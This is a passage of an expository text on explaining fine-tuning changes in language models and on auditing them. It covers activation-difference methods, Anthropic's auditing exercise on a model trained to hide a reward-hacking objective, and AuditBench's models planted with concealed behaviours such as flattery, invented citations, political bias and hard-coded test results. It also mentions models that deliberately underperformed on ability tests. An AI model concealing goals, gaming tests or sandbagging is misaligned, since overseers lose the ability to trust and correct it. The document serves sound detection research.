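| Onset | The explanation identifies when in training the cause appeared | Needs intermediate versions |
| Traceability | Each claim links to the data and settings behind it | Partial: training records must come from the provider |
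| Clarity | Readers can understand the claims and how certain they are | Possible |

Testing specificity and onset requires more versions of the model, but not access to their internals. The bank could make a placebo while it has access to a fine-tuning interface, but a customer of someone else's model could not. The assessment of robustness is also a little generous, because although anyone can paraphrase a prompt, checking whether the result survives a second training run requires the ability to train the model.

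### An experiment that used only outputs

Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to descriptions of 93 emergencies and used only the models' answers. The table gives the results for the base Llama-3.1-8B, the version trained on harmful advice, and the creative-writing placebo.

| Model | Urgent care recommended, original prompts | Effect of the clause, 95% interval |
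|---|---|---|
| Base | 46.2% | 2.2 to 17.2 points |
| Harmful | 2.2% | −4.3 to 5.4 points |
| Placebo | 48.4% | −4.3 to 12.9 points |

The middle column shows the clearest result. Using outputs alone, the experiment establishes that training on harmful advice nearly eliminated urgent-care recommendations, while training on other text (the placebo) did not.

The evidence about the clause is weaker. The researchers conclude that insensitivity to it is not specific to the medical training, but this holds only if the placebo was insensitive too. The intervals for the base model and the placebo overlap widely, and the researchers do not report a test of the difference, so the placebo may be just as sensitive as the base model.

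The harmful model may not have become less sensitive to the clause. The clause raised its rate of recommending urgent care from 2.2% to 3.2%, which is one more emergency out of 93. If the base model's rate rose by about 10 percentage points, the middle of its interval, its odds of recommending urgent care became about 1.5 times as high. The same change in odds would raise a rate of 2.2% to about 3.2%, as seen in the harmful model. The clause may therefore have had the same effect on both models' odds, but two or three recommendations are too few to tell. A fairer comparison would use milder or more severe cases, on which both models recommended urgent care at moderate rates.

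### When the earlier version is gone

All of these comparisons need answers from the earlier version, which may no longer be available even if the provider still accepts requests under its name. While monitoring border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change that matched an entry in the provider Together AI's changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

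Saved answers solve part of the problem. Model Equality Testing can use answers collected earlier as its reference, and methods like VibeCheck need only both models' answers to the same prompts. For ablation, the user must also have saved answers to the shortened prompts before knowing which words would matter.

The bank could prepare for this by making ten random versions of each of 200 letters, with different parts missing, and saving the current model's answers. After an update, it would send the same 2,000 prompts to the new model and fit one formula to both sets:

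s = b₀ + Σ_i b_i z_i + v (c₀ + Σ_i c_i z_i).

Here v is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and z_i is 1 if a feature such as the word "refund" is present. The coefficient c_i estimates how much the effect of feature i has changed. This works only for features that occur in enough of the letters, and nobody can later test a sentence that the archive does not contain.

If a developer never released the earlier version, outsiders cannot build such an archive. They could compare the new model with a related one, but that would measure the difference between two models rather than the effect of the fine-tuning. Related models also aren't reliably similar. Gao and colleagues found that successive Llama models gave similar answers, while some successive GPT models did not.

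The developer could run the comparison itself. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose that companies prepare a "transition report" for each important update, recording what changed, the evidence for its cause and any open questions. Outsiders could repeat the report's tests on the new version, but without access to the old one they would have to trust the developer's results for it.

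## How much does internal access add?

Researchers have tested most explanation methods on different models and different questions, so the published scores rarely show whether looking inside a model is worthwhile. In a fairer comparison, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and check which of two investigators finds it. One can only prompt the model, while the other also gets some readings of its internal representations.

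### Reading the fine-tuning from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues, who had also traced the false features in crosscoders, made such a comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs the weights of the base and fine-tuned models but not the fine-tuning data:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
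2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, and average over the texts: δ_j = mean(h_fine-tuned,j − h_base,j).
3. Translate each δ_j into words.
4. Add a multiple of δ_j to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answers unrelated prompts, and compare the answers with its usual ones.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. If the bank trained its model only on customer letters, the model might lean slightly towards letters and complaints even at the start of a recipe.

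For the third step, the researchers used the logit lens and a second tool, Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "table → table, river → river", and inserts the scaled difference at the last token. The model tends to continue with words related to the inserted difference. For a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered that model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included the phrase "cozy cat coffee".

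They applied the lens to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six hinted at a secret word in a game, and one was the cat model. GPT-5 acted as the investigator under two conditions. In one, it received the lens's words and 20 pairs of steered and unsteered answers. In the other, it received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. In both, it could send further prompts, which went to both the base and the fine-tuned model. A second model graded the investigator's description of the fine-tuning on a scale of 1 to 5.

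| Investigator | Further prompts allowed | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or more) | Details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompts only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator with the lens was more than twice as likely as the prompting investigator to identify the broad aim, with a tenth of the further prompts. The paper's claimed advantage of over 30 times on details is very imprecise, because 1% of 33 models is less than one model. The 1% is presumably a share of the 165 single runs, so one more success for the prompting investigator would have changed the ratio a lot. The gap between 30% and 1% is still large.

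A grade of 2 doesn't require much. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it was enough to say that the training was about baking. For the models trained on harmful advice, it was enough to name the subject or notice that the advice was bad.

The prompting investigator also had no systematic method. Kempf and colleagues found their Qwen model's harmful advice just by comparing answers. Even measuring length would have shown that the model had changed, since its answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496.

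### Why the traces were so plain

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by expecting baking everywhere. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state with

h′ = h_fine-tuned − [(h_fine-tuned − h_base) · δ / ‖δ‖²] δ.

This is activation patching restricted to one direction. It sets the hidden state's component along δ to the base model's value and leaves the rest unchanged. In all three models tested, the patch made the fine-tuning documents harder to predict. In two of them, it made ordinary text easier to predict, as expected if the direction represents overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much that patching almost any direction did some damage.

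Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no investigator's average grade was above 2. Sometimes the added text also made models learn less from the documents. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost its traces with the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well.

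The researchers found little or no trace of broad chat training, and fainter traces of more realistic training on a specialist subject, so they warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. The warning also applies to Delta-Crosscoder, which was tested on several of the same kinds of model. The bank's engineer might get a clear result from a model trained only on customer letters, but an unremarkable result would not show that the training had no other effects.

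### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic had human teams audit a model that researchers had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training is scored to get high scores. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to measure the value of any tool, and no team could repeat the exercise once it knew the answer.

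The company then replaced the people with AI agents, which can start over any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved the exercise in 13% of attempts. Agents often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

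Interpretability and the data search were key to these successes, so this exercise is evidence that access beyond prompts helps. But a customer who obtained a model's weights would still lack the training data. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same exercise it used to test them, so their success rates may be lower on other models.

Another agent in the same project only held conversations, running hundreds in parallel, and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to get that result. By contrast, *AuditBench* cites an exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on ability tests.

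### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (2026) tests the same question on far more models. It trains versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Each model learns its behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents that describe it, and is then trained not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produce 56 models.

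The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each set-up.

Three of the prompting tools, listed in the table, also had assisted versions, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results.

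| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts | 35.5% |
| The three prompting tools, unassisted | Prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Starting the answer, assisted | Prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's side, assisted | Prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, assisted | Prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The other internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, a second kind of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe hidden states in words. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by between 3 and 4 points on models with the stronger secrecy training.

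The assisted prompting tools helped mostly on the models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than about 2 points. If a real model had acquired a hidden behaviour in a similar way, this investigator would probably have missed it, whatever access it had.

In one case, the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one run of 16 with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it did so in eight, because features related to regulation suggested what to ask about. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the assisted prompting tools led to 15 each.

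Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped in this case. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies. This approach worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

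Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigation, because they often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

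### Why the studies disagree

The Activation Difference Lens easily beat prompting, while AuditBench's best tools needed only prompts. One likely reason for the difference is that none of AuditBench's internal tools compared the target model with its base model. They had to separate the planted behaviour from everything else in a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas the lens subtracts the base model's hidden states, which removes most of what the two models share.

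The lens study also used much weaker prompting. AuditBench's investigator gained nothing from its prompting tools until a second model helped it use them, and the investigator compared with the lens had no such help. In the lens study, 20 of the 33 models were trained on invented documents, and AuditBench found models trained this way the easiest to audit.

Neither study compared the lens with assisted prompting on the same models. Until one does, the evidence supports only the claim that, for a model with narrow training, access to both versions is very useful, while access to the internals of the final version alone has so far added less than better prompting. A more capable investigator might make better use of the internal tools, as *AuditBench* acknowledges.

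Some of AuditBench's tools also need more access than the term "black-box" suggests. They start the model's answer, write in its place or leave out the chat format, which a chat interface may not allow. An outsider limited to ordinary messages would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need internal access to examine a model closely. Their central point is that one prompt can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of prompts can prove that none exists without further assumptions. For example, the bank's limit on its sorting model's error rate depends on future letters resembling its archive, but an auditor looking for a rare trigger phrase cannot make a similar assumption.

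Casper and colleagues give several practical arguments for internal access. With gradients, an auditor can search for harmful inputs directly instead of guessing, and some of the most effective attacks on closed models began as gradient searches on open ones. Fine-tuning can show whether a model trained to refuse still has a dangerous ability. A developer who knows an auditor's test questions can change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Auditors also need documents, training data and the results of internal tests, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access.

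One of Casper and colleagues' examples is less convincing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's hidden states whether the user had said she was liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of answers. But a model that has just read "I am a conservative" will nearly always represent that fact, if only to understand the rest of the conversation. The classifier would therefore succeed whether or not the model panders, and the auditor would need patching to find out if the information affected the answers.

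*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Its reasons are that outputs are concrete evidence about the system, the same tests work on any design, and the developer risks less by allowing them. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This holds only for the prompts tried, and only if the auditor gets the same version as the public and the model does not behave differently when it detects a test. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because this one leaves open when auditors need more access.

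AuditBench supports a stronger reply, that an auditor with limited time might find more by improving the prompts than by studying hidden states, and that a misleading internal tool can make the audit worse. Casper and colleagues could answer that anyone with the weights can also send prompts, so internal access only adds options. They could also point out that AuditBench measures how often investigators find a behaviour that is present, whereas their main argument is about showing that a behaviour is absent. But internal methods cannot yet show absence in a large model either, and Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis at that scale as an open challenge.

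Safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks, which weakens it as an objection to internal access. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already work in similar ways.

Fine-tuning might also offer a compromise. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, in controlled settings, training a limited set of parameters on a small, fixed collection of prompts and answers brought out hidden behaviours. The auditor did not need to know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared this with other auditing methods.

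### What the European Commission can request

Some regulators can demand access that customers cannot buy. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*, consolidated text). It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

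Article 92 does not mention weights or hidden states. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. That wording seems to cover activation patching. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, as long as it suits the aims of the evaluation. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

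The regulation's list does not name earlier versions of a model or its training data. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commission could still ask for them, but a provider might dispute whether a base model is part of the model under evaluation. Evaluators would need the base model to compare behaviour before and after fine-tuning. These powers belong to the Commission and its experts, so neither the bank nor the customer whose refund it denied gets access.

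### The methods side by side

The costs in this table come from particular experiments and worked examples. They vary with the length of the text and the precision required.

| Method | Access needed | Question answered | Cost | Strength of causal claim | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ablation | Text | Which parts of this prompt affected the answer? | 650 calls for 12 sentences | Strong for the deletion itself | Misses a reason that the prompt repeats |
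| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer | Which parts matter across many deletions? | 32–256 calls | Good if it predicts new deletions | Misses parts that act together |
| Matched pairs | Text | Does one attribute change decisions on average? | 400 calls for 200 letters | Strong for the wording tested | Covers only suspected factors |
| Self-explanation | Text | What reasons does the model give? | One call | None without a further test | Plausible reasons that had no effect |
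| Comparing answers | Text from both versions | How do the answers differ? | About 1,000 prompts to each version | Weak about the cause | Misses behaviour that the prompts do not bring out |
| Ablation on both versions | Text from both versions | Which words gained influence? | 400 calls per word | Strong for the change in effect | Noisy, and impossible once the old version is gone |
| Probing classifier | Internals of one model | Do the hidden states contain this information? | A labelled set of texts | None | The model may not use the information |
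| Attention shifts and CKA | Internals of both versions | Which layers changed? | One run of each version per text | None | Large changes may not matter |
| Crosscoder | Internals of both models | Which concepts differ? | 100–200 million tokens of training | Weak until steering confirms it | Features that only seem new |
| Activation Difference Lens | Internals of both versions | What was the fine-tuning about? | The openings of 10,000 texts, run through both versions | Moderate, with steering | Fails when the training data was mixed |
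| Activation patching | Internals of both versions | Do these hidden states produce the behaviour? | One patched run per text and location | Strong for the states copied | Misses causes that can replace each other |
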